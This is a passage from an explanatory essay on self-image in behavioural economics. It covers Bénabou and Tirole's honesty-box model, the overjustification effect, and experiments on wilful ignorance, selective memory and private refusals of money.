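The generous travellers in this example would pay regardless of what they believed about themselves. At a price of £4, though, a generous traveller loses 1 by paying, so she needs another reason to pay. If q is 0.8, a selfish traveller would lose 3.5 by paying and gain at most 3.2 in self-image, so anyone who paid would prove that she was generous. If nobody usually paid, a generous traveller would gain 3.2 × (1 − p) in self-image by paying, where p is the probability she would later assign to being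 generous if she didn't pay. When p is 0.6, the gain is 1.28, which is enough to make her pay. When p is 0.8, it is only 0.64, so she doesn't. This more confident traveller would still pay if all generous people normally did, since not paying would then count against her, but Bénabou and Tirole assume that people settle on whichever pattern is better for both types. They use this result to explain the zeal of adolescents, recent immigrants and new converts, who have more to prove to themselves than people with settled values.

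### How a reward can spoil a good deed

A reward gives a person another possible explanation for her good deed, so the deed is weaker evidence of her good character. Psychologists call the resulting loss of motivation the *overjustification effect*. Bénabou and Tirole derive it by assuming that people differ in two hidden traits, generosity and love of money.

The effect requires people whose concern for self-image changes what they do. Suppose that paying still costs 2 and is still worth 0.5 to a selfish traveller, but is now worth only 0.8 to a generous one. The chance of forgetting is 0.35, so proof of generosity is worth 4 × 0.35 = 1.4. This is more than the generous traveller's loss of 1.2 from paying but less than the selfish traveller's loss of 1.5, so all the generous travellers pay and none of the selfish ones do.

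The farmer now fits the box with a machine that gives a voucher to everyone who pays. Half of the generous travellers and half of the selfish ones value the voucher at 2, and the others don't want it. A traveller will later remember that there was a voucher, but may forget whether she wanted it.

Everyone who wants the voucher pays. If the generous travellers who don't want it also paid, 80% of travellers would be paying, and only three quarters of those would be generous. A payment would then be worth 1.4 × 0.75 = 1.05 in self-image, which is less than the 1.2 it costs these travellers, so they stop paying. The share who pay falls from 60% to 50%. Payers are now no more likely to be generous than anyone else, so paying can't improve anyone's self-image.

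In the full model, people choose how much good to do. Someone who does an amount a, at a cost to herself of ka²/2, receives a reward of y for each unit. Let v be the value she puts on doing good and m the value she puts on money. When she looks back, she can work out only the total v + ym from what she did, and she has to guess how much of it was v. Suppose that v and m vary independently between people and follow normal distributions with variances σv² and σm². Her best guess is that v accounts for a fraction

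ρ = σv² / (σv² + y²σm²)

of the amount by which her total differs from the average. With no reward, ρ is 1, and she gives her generosity all the credit. As the reward grows, ρ shrinks towards 0, and she can improve her self-image less and less by doing more. If µ is the weight she gives to thinking herself generous, she will do

a = (v + ym)/k + µρ.

A larger reward increases (v + ym)/k, which is the ordinary effect of an incentive, but it reduces µρ, so it can raise or lower the total. For one of their graphs, Bénabou and Tirole set the average of v at 4, the average of m at 1, σm/σv at 0.2 and µ at 12. If k is 1, the average person does 16 units of good without a reward, 16.5 with a reward of 1, and only 14.9 with a reward of 6. The average then rises again, passing 16 when the reward is a little over 9.

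People may also dislike thinking of themselves as greedy. If so, even a tiny reward can do harm, because it allows someone who does a great deal of good to suspect herself of doing it for the money, a suspicion she could not have if there were no reward.

The pattern fits William Upton's 1973 finding that payment put off regular blood donors and attracted people who had never given. But those donors may have worried about what other people would think, which Bénabou and Tirole model with the same equations as self-image. In an earlier paper, they suggested that rewards can also backfire because people may take a large reward as a hint that the task is unpleasant or that they are not good at it. They acknowledge that incentives generally work, for instance in ordinary jobs.

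### Escalating commitment and forbidden thoughts

The traveller was protecting a belief about her character. Bénabou and Tirole apply the same reasoning to people who have put a lot into something and want to believe it was worth it.

Suppose a farmer enjoys looking forward to life on his land, and his enjoyment is proportional to his acreage multiplied by how much he thinks he loves farming. A given increase in that belief is worth ten times as much to him with 100 acres as with 10. He can strengthen the belief by putting more money into the farm, since he will later take the investment as evidence that he loves farming. But he then has more at stake, and so a stronger reason to invest next year. This *escalating commitment* can keep a farmer on the land after it stops being profitable, or lead a manager to keep funding a doomed project. Owning more land can make the farmer worse off overall,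 because he spends so much on convincing himself that it will make him happy.

A record of good deeds can be an asset of the same kind. If it is, a traveller who has paid at stalls for thirty years has more to lose by not paying today's £2 than someone who has just moved to the country. But thirty years of honesty should also have made her surer of herself, and that certainty made the generous traveller less likely to pay when the price was £4. Either effect could be stronger in this model, so it doesn't predict in general whether one good deed leads to another.

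Bénabou and Tirole cite a 1987 study by Ziva Kunda as evidence that people with more at stake believe what suits them. Women who drank a lot of coffee found a fake medical article linking caffeine to breast disease less credible than women who drank little. Men, who were not at risk, showed no such difference. The study is good evidence that people want comfortable beliefs, but weaker evidence for escalating commitment, because the women only judged an article and gave nothing up to protect a belief.

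Bénabou and Tirole also use the model to explain taboos on merely considering certain things. Suppose a voter hears that somebody is buying votes. There is a 10% chance that the buyer would offer enough to leave the voter 20 better off, after allowing for what his vote means to him. By refusing to ask about the price, he gives up an average gain of 10% × 20 = 2. If he asks and the offer is low, he will keep his vote but remember that he asked. He does better not to ask if that memory would damage his self-image by more than 2.

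Working out the price in his head can change what a person believes about himself, just as asking the price would. A traveller's beliefs about herself can also change if she calculates the odds that there is a camera at the stall, even if she then pays. Bénabou and Tirole quote the anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who wrote of such trade-offs that "to compare is to destroy", and point out that nobody had properly explained what the comparison destroys. They argue that it destroys a person's belief that there are things he would never do. Similar reasoning can explain why people avoid learning whom their choices harm.

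A taboo of this kind keeps the voter from finding out about offers he would have been glad to accept. If he keeps it only because he enjoys thinking well of himself, he is generally worse off for having it. But it can be worth keeping if it protects him from temptations he would later regret giving in to.

### Is the future self just another audience?

This looks a lot like planning for approval. The selfish traveller pays so that she will think well of herself later. Bénabou and Tirole describe their model as a game between a person's earlier and later selves, and in the 2005 paper the equations are the same whether the audience is other people or the person's own future self.

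The objection is right about the selfish traveller, who wants what Adam Smith called praise rather than praise-worthiness, even though the praise comes from herself. It is wrong about the generous traveller at the £2 stall. She is better off paying even if she will remember her motive perfectly, so she doesn't need to impress anyone, including herself.

Even the selfish traveller, though, is not seeking other people's approval. She would lose her reason to pay if she were certain to remember her motive, or if she were going to forget both the motive and the payment. A pill that erased her memory of the afternoon would therefore remove her reason to pay, just as a guarantee of secrecy would for someone who wants the neighbours' approval.

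The traveller's future self is also harder to deceive than a neighbour in one respect, because a button dropped through the slot may impress the neighbour, but the traveller will remember that it was a button. But she also wants to believe that she is honest, which makes her easier to deceive than a neighbour who has no particular wish to believe it. The travellers in the example recognise this wish and allow for it. Real people may not, and Bénabou and Tirole note that their predictions about behaviour become stronger if people forget that they sometimes act to flatter themselves.

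The objection also depends on the verdict coming later. In Bodner and Prelec's model, it comes at the moment of choice. One part of the person acts while another part interprets the act, much as Smith's impartial spectator does. A traveller who judged herself this way would still have her reason to pay after taking the pill, so whether she paid could in principle show which model describes her better. But she might also pay because she was following a rule or thinking of the farmer.

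She also doesn't have to plan anything consciously. If she felt ashamed the last few times she took something without paying, she may now pay out of habit. The model would describe her choices fairly well even though she never thinks about her future opinion of herself. It would describe them less well if her circumstances changed. For example, someone who was calculating would stop paying once she started keeping a candid diary, while someone acting out of habit would probably continue.

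Protecting a self-image is most like planning for approval when a person values her self-image because it helps her persuade others. Someone who wants to believe in her own honesty so that she will seem honest ultimately wants other people's good opinion. But she can't get that belief just by behaving well in front of them, because she would know that she might have been doing it for show. She needs to have acted honestly at least sometimes when nobody was there, so a promise that nobody will find out doesn't remove her reason to be honest.

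## Why do people who want to be good avoid knowing what their choices do?

The traveller at the fruit stall can go on thinking of herself as honest by paying £2, but there may be cheaper ways. Suppose the price card has blown face down in the grass. She knows that on some days it reads "£2" and on others "Windfalls, please help yourself". She could turn it over in a second. If she leaves it there and takes a bag without paying, the farmer may lose £2, but she will never have decided to cheat him. Economists call this *wilful ignorance*, which means declining free information about how one's choice affects others.

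### The button experiment

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) devised the standard test in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*. They reduced the dictator game to two options and made the stranger's payment depend on which of two versions of the game the dictator was playing.

| Dictator's choice | Dictator gets | Stranger gets if their interests conflict | Stranger gets if their interests agree |
|---|---|---|---|
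| Option A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| Option B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

When dictators knew they were in the conflict version, 74% gave up $1 so that the stranger would get $4 more. Other dictators knew only that the two versions were equally likely. They could click a button to find out for free which one they were in, but only 56% did.

Choosing not to look is odd if people give because they care about the stranger. A dictator who doesn't look may as well take the $6, because the stranger gets $3 on average whichever option she picks. If she looks and picks the better option for him, he always gets $5, and she loses $1 half the time. On average, looking gives him an extra $2 for 50 cents of her money, the same four-to-one exchange that about three quarters of the informed dictators accepted. Dana, Weber and Kuang conclude that many of them had been fair mainly because they disliked appearing unfair, to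 themselves or to others.

The experiment was small, with only 19 dictators making the informed choice and 32 given the button, 18 of whom (56%) clicked it. But later studies found much the same. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 22 studies with 6,531 participants and found that 40% avoided the information. Generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when everyone was informed.

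Rates of ignorance vary widely around this average, from 16% to 73% in 14 studies that used this game, according to *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025). Lind and colleagues used a design very close to the original, and 78% of their dictators looked at the payoffs, according to the AEA RCT Registry, where economists post plans for their experiments. Hiding the payoffs also didn't significantly increase selfish choices in their experiment.

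Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, made the experiment double-blind. Each dictator went alone to a table with two folders, one showing the stranger's payoffs and one hiding them, and opened whichever she preferred. She then took her money from an envelope and dropped the stranger's share into a box. The experimenters never knew who had done what, yet 53% of the dictators opened the folder that hid the payoffs. In the conflict version, 78% were generous when they had to know the payoffs, compared with 22% when they could avoid knowing. The fall in the original experiment was smaller, from 74% to 37%. Larson and Capra recruited only 54 students, including the recipients, so these percentages are rough, but they suggest that people avoid the information even when they have no experimenter to impress.

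### How much of the ignorance is wilful?

Some people may not press the button because they are in a hurry or don't understand why it matters. To find out how many, Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, ran a control condition in which the dictator's payment went to a third person. The person choosing had nothing to gain from either option, and so had no selfish choice to excuse. The button and the stranger's payoffs stayed the same.

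In Exley and Kessler's first study, 67% of participants avoided the information when their own money was at stake, and 54% did when it wasn't. The 13-point difference is 19% of the original 67%, so by this method image concerns explain 19% of the ignorance in that study. Across six studies, the share ranges from 14% to 34%. Bénabou and Henkel report a range of 19% to 34% because they leave out the study with the 14% estimate, where the difference was significant only at the 10% level. Exley and Kessler's estimates also include any concern about what the experimenter might think.

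Earlier researchers often measured strategic ignorance by comparing how many people avoid the information with how many are selfish when informed. In Exley and Kessler's first study, that comparison would have put the share due to image at 51%. It overstates the share by counting a generous person who didn't understand what the button was for as someone protecting her self-image. It can also understate the share, since a person who would be selfish anyway might still prefer not to know.

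Some of the remaining ignorance seems to arise because participants dislike choosing between two other people or learning that they are in the less attractive version of the game. When Exley and Kessler changed the payoffs to remove both problems, ignorance in the control condition fell by another 7 to 12 percentage points. But inattention appears to matter more. In one version, both payments went to the person choosing, and 55% still didn't look. Those who took option A without looking earned 90 cents on average, when they could have earned $1.05 by looking, and few people would give up that money on purpose. Participants did care about the payoffs, since 97% chose the option that was better for both people when they knew which one it was.

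These figures concern why people don't look, but someone who missed the button out of haste may still be pleased to have an excuse afterward. In four of the five studies that made the comparison, selfish choices in the conflict version rose by 20 to 28 points when participants could stay ignorant. Excuses need not explain all of this increase, because a hasty person who hasn't looked has no particular reason to turn down the larger payment. The same applies to the original experiment, where nearly everyone who didn't click took the $6.

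Other experiments have changed how easy it is to stay ignorant. Bénabou and Henkel describe a study by Grossman (2014) in which some dictators stayed ignorant unless they clicked, others had to say whether they wanted to know, and others found out unless they asked not to. Significantly fewer dictators stayed ignorant when they had to say, and almost none did when they had to ask not to know. Bénabou and Henkel infer that people find it harder to think of themselves as altruistic after actively refusing to know. However, Exley and Kessler found that making people choose also cut ignorance from 45% to 20% in a version of the control condition, where nobody had an image to protect. This weakens Grossman's result as evidence for self-image. Larson and Capra's students also had to choose actively, and slightly more than half chose ignorance.

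An experiment by Serra-Garcia and Szech (2022), also described by Bénabou and Henkel, is more revealing because it put a price on ignorance. Each participant received an envelope that was equally likely to hold a $10 donation to charity or nothing. Participants could open it or leave it closed, and then either take about $2.50 for themselves or give the charity whatever the envelope held. Slightly under half left it closed when opening was free. About 70% did when opening cost 10 cents, and about 30% did when opening earned them 10 cents. In that last case, a purely selfish person should have opened the envelope and then taken the $2.50. Those who left it closed must have either disliked the bother of opening it or valued not knowing, though few seem to have valued ignorance highly, since 10 cents either way changed so many decisions.

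Laziness also doesn't easily explain why, in an early version of Zachary Grossman and Joël van der Weele's *Self-image and strategic ignorance in moral dilemmas* (2013), many people looked up the other person's payoffs after deciding but not before. Looking afterward takes the same effort, but the information can no longer oblige anyone to give up money. Feiler (2014), whom Bénabou and Henkel cite, also found that some people who avoid the information choose generously when they can't avoid it. A reasonable conclusion is that some of the people who don't press the button are wilfully ignorant, but only a minority.

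### Why not looking gives so little away

*Self-Image and Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and van der Weele, 2017) uses a self-signalling model to explain how people can avoid learning what their choices do without concluding that they are selfish. Someone who takes the money without looking learns less about her own preferences than someone who takes it knowing the harm, so she can continue to believe that she would have acted well if she had known. This would not work if only selfish people chose not to look, because anyone who remembered not looking should then conclude that she was selfish.

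People who overlook the button can make that belief reasonable, as a small example with invented numbers shows. Of 100 dictators, 80 are generous and 20 are reluctant. The reluctant ones don't care about the stranger, but they like to think of themselves as generous. They value this at $1.30 times the probability they later assign to being generous. As at the honesty box, they will remember what they did but not why.

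Suppose first that everyone knows the game is the conflict version. The generous dictators choose option B. A reluctant dictator who took the $6 would later know that she wasn't generous. If she chooses B like everyone else, she will later think there is an 80% chance she is generous, which is worth $1.04 to her. This is more than the $1 she gives up, so all 100 dictators choose B.

Now hide the payoffs behind a button, and suppose that 40 of the generous dictators are too hurried to press it and take option A. The other 40 press it and do what is best for the stranger. If none of the reluctant dictators looks, 60 people stay ignorant and 40 of them are generous. A reluctant dictator can compare three courses of action:

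| What she does | Average money | Later estimate that she is generous | Average value of that estimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't look, takes option A | $6.00 | 67% | $0.87 | $6.87 |
| Looks, then does what is best for the stranger | $5.50 | 100% | $1.30 | $6.80 |
| Looks, then takes option A regardless | $6.00 | 100% if interests agree, 0% if they conflict | $0.65 | $6.65 |

She does best by not looking, and so do the other 19, although all 20 would have given if they had known. They make up a third of the people who stay ignorant, which is near the top of Exley and Kessler's range. The other two thirds are generous people in a hurry, and the 20 can think fairly well of themselves only because these people stay ignorant too.

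This may also help to explain why active choice is so effective. Suppose that when everyone has to say whether she wants to know, only eight generous dictators carelessly decline. If all 20 reluctant ones declined too, each would later think there was only a 29% chance that she was generous, so she would do better to look and give. In equilibrium, about nine of the 20 stay ignorant, and the share of all dictators who stay ignorant falls from 60% to about 17%. Asking the question means that fewer generous dictators stay ignorant through oversight, which makes it harder for reluctant ones who stay ignorant to believe they are generous.

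People who pay 10 cents to stay ignorant can't excuse their ignorance as an oversight, because they paid for it deliberately. Bénabou and Henkel suggest that not knowing might still do less damage to self-image, because it may be easier to forget than an explicit refusal to share or may leave a person unsure exactly how selfish she is. Taking $6 in full knowledge shows that she values $1 for herself above $4 for a stranger, while declining to look shows only that she didn't want to face the question.

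Like the travellers at the honesty box, the dictators in the example judge themselves correctly on average. But someone who doesn't see her decision not to look as a bad sign will think too well of herself.

Some people seem to avoid information to keep themselves from acting selfishly. Grossman and Hua cite two studies in which some people avoided learning their own payoffs, apparently so that they wouldn't be tempted away from a generous choice. The voter who refused to ask what a vote buyer would pay was protecting himself in a similar way. Grossman and Hua describe this kind of ignorance as rare and easily disrupted.

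### Leaving the situation

The traveller could also take another path and never reach the stall. The people who took $9 to quit Dana, Cain and Dawes's $10 dictator game did something similar. In another such experiment, which Bénabou and Henkel describe, Broberg and colleagues (2007) asked dictators how much they would accept to erase their decision, and 64% would leave for less than they had been given to divide.

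Dictators in those experiments had already decided how to share the money. Lazear, Malmendier and Weber (2012) let people avoid that decision by staying out of the dictator game, in which case they received a smaller sum and the other person got nothing. Bénabou and Henkel report that a significant fraction stayed out, although the overwhelming majority gave something when they had to play. As with the $9 exit, neither selfishness nor generosity explains this. Those who stayed out seem to have expected that they would give more than they wanted to if they played.

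One could also describe people who avoid this knowledge as guarding against a temptation to give, much as a dieter avoids a bakery. Bénabou and Henkel reply that the temptation most naturally comes from the shame a person would feel if she kept everything, so she is still protecting her self-image. But the temptation need not come from shame, since a soft-hearted person might give on impulse and regret it by the evening.

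Outside the laboratory, Adena and Huck (2020) studied people who saw an appeal to help disadvantaged schoolchildren while buying opera tickets online. To continue without donating, some had to tick "I have donated already" or "No, thank you". Others could continue without ticking anything, and they donated significantly less. Bénabou and Henkel attribute the difference to self-image, because ticking a box forces a customer to lie or admit that she isn't giving, while an appeal she scrolls past is easy to forget. They rule out social image because the opera house can see who donates either way.

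That argument overlooks two things. The opera house sees who donated, but without the boxes it can't tell whether a customer who gave nothing refused or didn't notice the appeal. A customer who ticks a box to refuse is therefore also letting the opera house know. And the boxes may have worked mainly by getting customers to read the appeal, just as a compulsory question gets more people to look at a stranger's payoffs.

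Some people also avoid fundraisers in person. DellaVigna and colleagues (2012) found that many householders arranged to be out when they knew a collector was coming, and Andreoni and colleagues (2017) found that shoppers left a supermarket by a different door to avoid a request. Bénabou and Henkel accept that social pressure may explain some of this. Someone who leaves by another door may be more worried about disappointing the collector than about feeling disappointed in herself.

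### Risk, advice and other people's decisions

People who can't avoid a choice can still look for an excuse to favour themselves. In Christine Exley's 2016 lottery experiment, the excuse was the risk that a charity would get nothing. The choices that involved only the charity served as a control, like the one in her later study with Kessler, because they showed how people treat a risk when they have nothing to gain from an excuse.

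People can also excuse a selfish choice by coming to believe it is a good one. Gneezy and colleagues (2020, summarized by Bénabou and Henkel) asked participants to recommend one of two investments to a client. One paid the adviser a commission but gave the client a lower return. Advisers recommended it more often if they learned about the commission before evaluating the investments than if they learned afterward, and those who learned first were also more likely to choose it for themselves. Both groups could earn the commission, so greed alone doesn't explain the difference. Those who knew early could persuade themselves that the investment was good while they were still deciding, but only when its risks were open to interpretation.

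People who want to be good may need such beliefs most. Bosch-Rosa and colleagues (2024) found that investors who could pass some of their losses on to others judged the same project more likely to succeed. This optimism accounted for about a third of the extra money they put at risk. In a further experiment, the others also shared the gains, and investors were on average no more optimistic than when they bore their losses themselves. Only those who had earlier given money in a dictator game were more optimistic. Bénabou and Henkel interpret this to mean that someone who knows she is selfish, or doesn't mind being selfish, has no reason to deceive herself about the risk.

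Other people can provide an excuse too. Dana, Weber and Kuang compare this to driving past a stranded motorist, hoping somebody else will stop. Generosity also fell in their additional treatments, where the dictator could rely on another dictator or leave it unclear what had caused an unfair outcome.

People can also get someone else to make the selfish decision. In *Do proposers strategically hide information from intermediaries in dictator games?* (2023), a dictator could withhold information from an intermediary who then divided the money. Dictators were more willing to get a selfish outcome this way than by choosing it themselves. Bénabou and Henkel cite a 2010 study of delegation by Hamman and colleagues as evidence that such excuses work even when they are fairly transparent, since people in the study felt less responsible for selfish outcomes they had deliberately brought about. Other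 people can also help someone stay ignorant. In an experiment described in the AEA RCT Registry, about a quarter of the decision makers preferred advisers who would keep the information from them.

Delegation is harder to interpret than the button. A dictator who acts through an intermediary may just want to keep the recipient from knowing whom to blame, which doesn't require deceiving herself. The best sign of some self-deception is that people who delegate report feeling less responsible, although they might also say this to make a better impression on the researcher.

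### Remembering the kind acts

People who knowingly do something selfish, without an excuse, may still forget it. Bénabou and Henkel cite Saucet and Villeval (2019) and Carlson and colleagues (2020), who found that people remember their moral acts better than their selfish ones. In the honesty-box model, travellers forget their motives but remember whether they paid. If they also tend to forget the times they didn't pay, they have less reason to pay.

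The effect can be large. In the honesty-box example, when there was an 80% chance of forgetting her motive, every selfish traveller paid, because not paying would have cut her estimate of her own generosity from 60% to zero. The result changes if a traveller who forgets her motive also has a 50% chance of forgetting an unpaid bag. If she assumes that having no memory of a bag means she took none, she returns to her 60% estimate. Not paying then leaves her with an average estimate of 30%, so the self-image she gains by paying is worth 4 × 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.96, which is less than the 1.5 that paying costs her. As before, some selfish travellers still pay, and their share settles at about 45%.

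A traveller who knew that her memory was selective would ask herself how many unpaid bags she might have forgotten, and lower her opinion of herself. Bénabou and Henkel think that people make only part of this correction. Their evidence comes from studies of intelligence and professional ability, in which people who recalled their results selectively also ended up with inflated opinions of themselves. It is less certain that the same is true of generosity. A kind act may also be more memorable for reasons unrelated to self-image, for instance because the recipient said thank you.

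### Thinking well of oneself without doing good

A person who cares about the stranger gets what she wants only if he receives the money. If she instead wants to think well of herself, she can give, but she may also succeed by not pressing the button, staying out of the game or forgetting what she did. Self-image can therefore lead people both to be honest at an unattended stall and to avoid turning over the price card.

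Caring more about having a good self-image doesn't necessarily help. If the reluctant dictators in the button example valued it at $5 instead of $1.30, about 13 of the 20 would still choose not to look. Once the first few looked and gave, looking would be a weaker sign of generosity, and not looking would hurt a person's self-image less. Asking all of them whether they wanted to know reduced the number who didn't look to nine, even though they cared no more about their self-image. Linh Vu, lead author of *Ignorance by Choice*, suspects that moralistic appeals may even make ignorance more attractive by threatening people's self-image, although she says this needs more testing. She suggests making the ethical option the default instead, so that people who don't want to think about the choice still do some good.

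## How can self-image be told apart from altruism, social image and confusion?

Exley and Kessler used a control condition to estimate how much of the ignorance in the button experiment came from image concerns. Other evidence for self-image needs similar checks, because someone who privately gives a stranger $3 may be acting from altruism, social image or self-image, or may have misunderstood the task. Bénabou and Henkel cite a 2025 study by Koppel and colleagues in which 22% of participants misunderstood something important about the game.

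Researchers can remove every observer, as in a double-blind game, or add a control task like Exley and Kessler's, in which no choice reflects on anyone's character. They can also draw participants' attention to themselves, or change what a choice implies about the person who makes it. The most convincing experiments create situations where altruism and social image both predict the opposite of what self-image predicts.

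Control tasks are most useful for ruling out confusion. In experiments by Eil and Rao (2011) and Möbius and colleagues (2022), which Bénabou and Henkel review, participants took an IQ test and received partial information about their rank. They revised their opinions of themselves about as much as they should have after good news, but too little after bad news. The difference disappeared when the news was about a meaningless card ranking or a robot's score. People who didn't understand the information would have treated good and bad news alike.

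The same method helps explain why people remember their kind acts better than their selfish ones. Carlson and colleagues found that participants recalled giving more in dictator games than they had, but not when a computer had chosen for them. So the bias depends on having made the choice oneself. It could still involve social image, because a participant who wants to impress the researcher has a reason to exaggerate her own gifts but not the computer's.

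### Refusing money in private

In *Political Identity*, Bursztyn, Callen and colleagues (2020) tested whether people would give up money to protect an identity that no one else could see. In 2013, 1,152 men aged 18 to 35 in three Pakistani cities filled in a personality survey for 300 rupees. Each man then opened an envelope offering a bonus of 100 or 500 rupees, at a time when a manual worker earned 400 to 500 rupees a day. To get the bonus, he had to tick a box saying that he gratefully thanked the funder for its generosity. Some men read that the funder was the US government, and others that it was the Lahore University of Management Sciences.

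Half the men read on their forms that they would have privacy. The others read that they would hand in their letters at the front of the room, in view of other participants. The table shows how many of the 144 men in each group refused the bonus.

| Funder and bonus | Refused, expecting privacy | Refused, expecting others to see |
|---|---|---|
| US government, 100 rupees | 25.2% | 17.0% |
| Lahore university, 100 rupees | 8.4% | 11.1% |
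| US government, 500 rupees | 9.7% | 14.8% |
| Lahore university, 500 rupees | 5.6% | 9.7% |

A quarter of the men offered 100 rupees by the US government refused the money in private, giving up about a fifth of a day's wage. Altruism doesn't explain this, because refusing helped nobody. The men probably weren't trying to send the US government a message either, since the median refuser thought that 87% of the others in the room had accepted.

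Social image seems to have worked in the opposite direction. For the 100-rupee offers, expecting an audience reduced refusals of American money by 10.9 percentage points relative to refusals of the university's money (p = 0.047). Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some men who disliked the United States went along with what they took to be the majority. If so, men who doubted that their choice would stay private would have been more likely to accept the money, so such doubts can't explain the private refusals.

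The second result is much less certain than the first. With 500 rupees at stake, more men refused American money when they expected an audience, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The "public" condition was also weak, because the letter went back into an envelope before anyone handed it in. The experiment gives good evidence that some men refused in private, but not that an audience generally makes people more willing to accept the money.

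Bursztyn and colleagues also found private refusals elsewhere. In 2015, they used a tablet to make the 100-rupee American offer to 611 men in their homes around Lahore, and 34% refused. A random extra payment kept the interviewer from working out who had accepted.

The refusals were specifically about the United States. In the first study, about 70% of the men who privately refused the 100 rupees had a negative view of the US government, compared with 15% of those who accepted. The two groups hardly differed in their views of the Japanese government. But ticking the box meant expressing gratitude as well as accepting the money. A man who wasn't grateful and dislikes saying things he doesn't mean might have refused without thinking about what kind of man he is. Comparing the US government with the university doesn't rule this out, because he may have been happy to thank the university. The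 lower refusal rate at 500 rupees doesn't rule it out either, since people who dislike lying may still do it for enough money.

Bursztyn and colleagues also take their idea of identity from Akerlof and Kranton, who treat it as a set of payoffs rather than beliefs. The experiment shows that some people will pay to avoid acting against an identity, but not that they were using their choices as evidence about themselves.

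### Refusing to help sick children

In *Ends versus Means*, Bénabou, Falk and Henkel (2024) designed choices in which a person who refused gave up someone else's money instead of their own. They gave 593 participants, mostly students, a series of online tasks. In the simplest one, each participant chose between sending €15 to a charity for children with cancer and sending €2 to another participant, and 93% chose the charity.

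In another task, participants could send the €15 to the charity only by submitting the statement "I support the destruction of the environment." If they instead submitted a statement in support of protecting the environment, €2 went to another participant. The choice was anonymous, did not affect their own pay, and would not count towards any opinion poll. Still, 44% chose the pro-environment statement, so the charity got nothing from them.

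Altruism would have led participants to make the opposite choice, since nearly everyone agreed that the €15 did more good. Confusion can't explain most of the refusals either. When Bénabou and colleagues gave 122 other people versions of the tasks in which the acceptable action also led to the better outcome, between 88% and 96% chose it. Participants might have worried about what the researchers would think, but the researchers had attached the donation to the abhorrent statement themselves, so they would know why someone submitted it.

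There are still two explanations that don't involve self-image. A participant might follow a rule against endorsing terrible things. Or she might value expressing her support for the environment in itself, as some people are thought to value voting for the better candidate even when their vote can't affect the result. Two of the other tasks show that both motives are plausible:

- Each participant made the last choice in a group of six, after someone else's choice had already cancelled the group's €15 donation. She could make a gesture in favour of the lost donation, which did nothing, or send €2 to someone outside the group.
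- Each participant moved a figure past a row of red traffic lights. The instructions described stopping at them as the rule of the game, but nobody enforced it, and waiting at every light cost her about €2.

At least a fifth of participants made the empty gesture in the first task, and at least a fifth followed the pointless rule in the second, but they weren't consistently the same people. Choices were largely uncorrelated across the six tasks that set a principle against a better outcome, and only 10% of participants stuck to the principle in four or more. A general respect for rules therefore doesn't explain the refusals well, because someone with that attitude should also have waited at the lights.

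The lack of consistency is also hard to explain by a general desire to see oneself as principled. A supporter of the self-image explanation could reply that people care about different parts of their identity, so a committed environmentalist might still be willing to walk through a red light. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test unless researchers find out in advance which parts matter to each person.

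### Discounts that put people off

Bénabou and Tirole's theory of rewards explains why someone would turn down a better price, which a rule against saying certain things does not. In their theory, a customer who gets a bargain can't tell whether she bought something to help a charity or to save money. Dubé, Luo and Fang (2017) tested this with a large mobile-phone company in China. Customers received text messages offering discounted cinema tickets, and in some cases the company promised to donate to charity if they bought one.

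Larger discounts sold more tickets when there was no donation, as did larger donations when the discount was fixed. But when a purchase triggered a moderate or large donation, sales rose with the discount at first and then fell. In a follow-up survey, customers gave lower ratings for "feeling good about themselves" when a large donation came with a large discount.

Neither wanting cheap tickets nor wanting to help the charity explains why a larger discount would reduce sales. Social image explains it poorly too, because a customer who wants to boast about the donation can leave out how little she paid, but she can't hide the discount from herself. Dubé and colleagues report that other theories of how rewards reduce motivation can't explain the rise and fall in sales. A customer might also think that a generous donation and a very cheap ticket together sound too good to be true, even if she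 would trust either alone. The survey answers fit self-image better than suspicion, but people's reports of why they buy things aren't very reliable.

Gneezy and colleagues (2012) let customers name their own prices. Bénabou and Henkel describe three of their results:

- When customers learned that half of what they paid would go to charity, those who bought paid more, but fewer people bought.
- More people bought when the seller offered a fixed discount than when they could choose any price, including the discounted one.
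- People paid less when they had to pay the seller directly than when they paid anonymously.

On the self-image account, some customers in the first two cases walked away because they didn't want to pay much and didn't want to think of themselves as cheap. A fixed discount lets them pay a low price without having chosen it. But customers may also have walked away because they found it awkward to name a price or had no idea what would be fair.

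The third result is the most surprising, because people who care about their social image should pay more when the seller is watching. Bénabou and Henkel argue that paying in front of someone is weaker evidence of good character, because the customer may be doing it to look good. This could reduce payments only if it outweighs the pressure to impress the seller. The same theory could also have explained higher payments in front of the seller. An anonymous customer may also pay well because the seller has trusted her and she wants to return the favour.

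### Changing what a choice implies

A more direct test keeps the choice the same and changes what participants believe about the people who make it. Bénabou and Henkel describe an experiment by Schneider (2022) in which participants took a test that supposedly measures unconscious racism and saw their results. They then chose between two consumer goods after seeing what ten other people had picked. Participants who learned that the ten were right-wing extremists were willing to pay less for the good the extremists preferred. The experiment was double-blind, and telling participants that the researchers expected lower prices had no further effect, so the participants probably weren't trying to please anyone. But they may have found the product unpleasant simply because people they despised liked it.

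Henkel and Zimpelmann (2025) did something similar with investments. Participants saw how much ten stockholders and ten other people had given to charity, and then chose between stocks and a safe asset. Because the researchers picked the twenty people at random, some participants saw more generous stockholders than others did. The less the stockholders had given compared with the other ten people, the less likely participants were to invest in stocks, even though the stocks were the same.

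Mechtenberg and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a moral question, shortly before a vote on whether to ban the dehorning of cattle. They told half their participants that people who harm animals also tend to harm people. The others read that empathy with animals and empathy with humans are unrelated. The first group was more likely to intend to vote for the ban, and to say afterward that they had. Dehorning hurts a cow as much in either case, so concern for cattle doesn't explain the difference. But voters in the first group might have hoped that banning cruelty to animals would also reduce cruelty to people, or might have wanted to look kind to the researchers.

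These experiments test self-signalling more directly than the private refusals do, because they change the evidence that a choice provides about a person. A rule such as "don't buy shares" wouldn't depend on how much ten strangers gave to charity.

### Mirrors and personal standards

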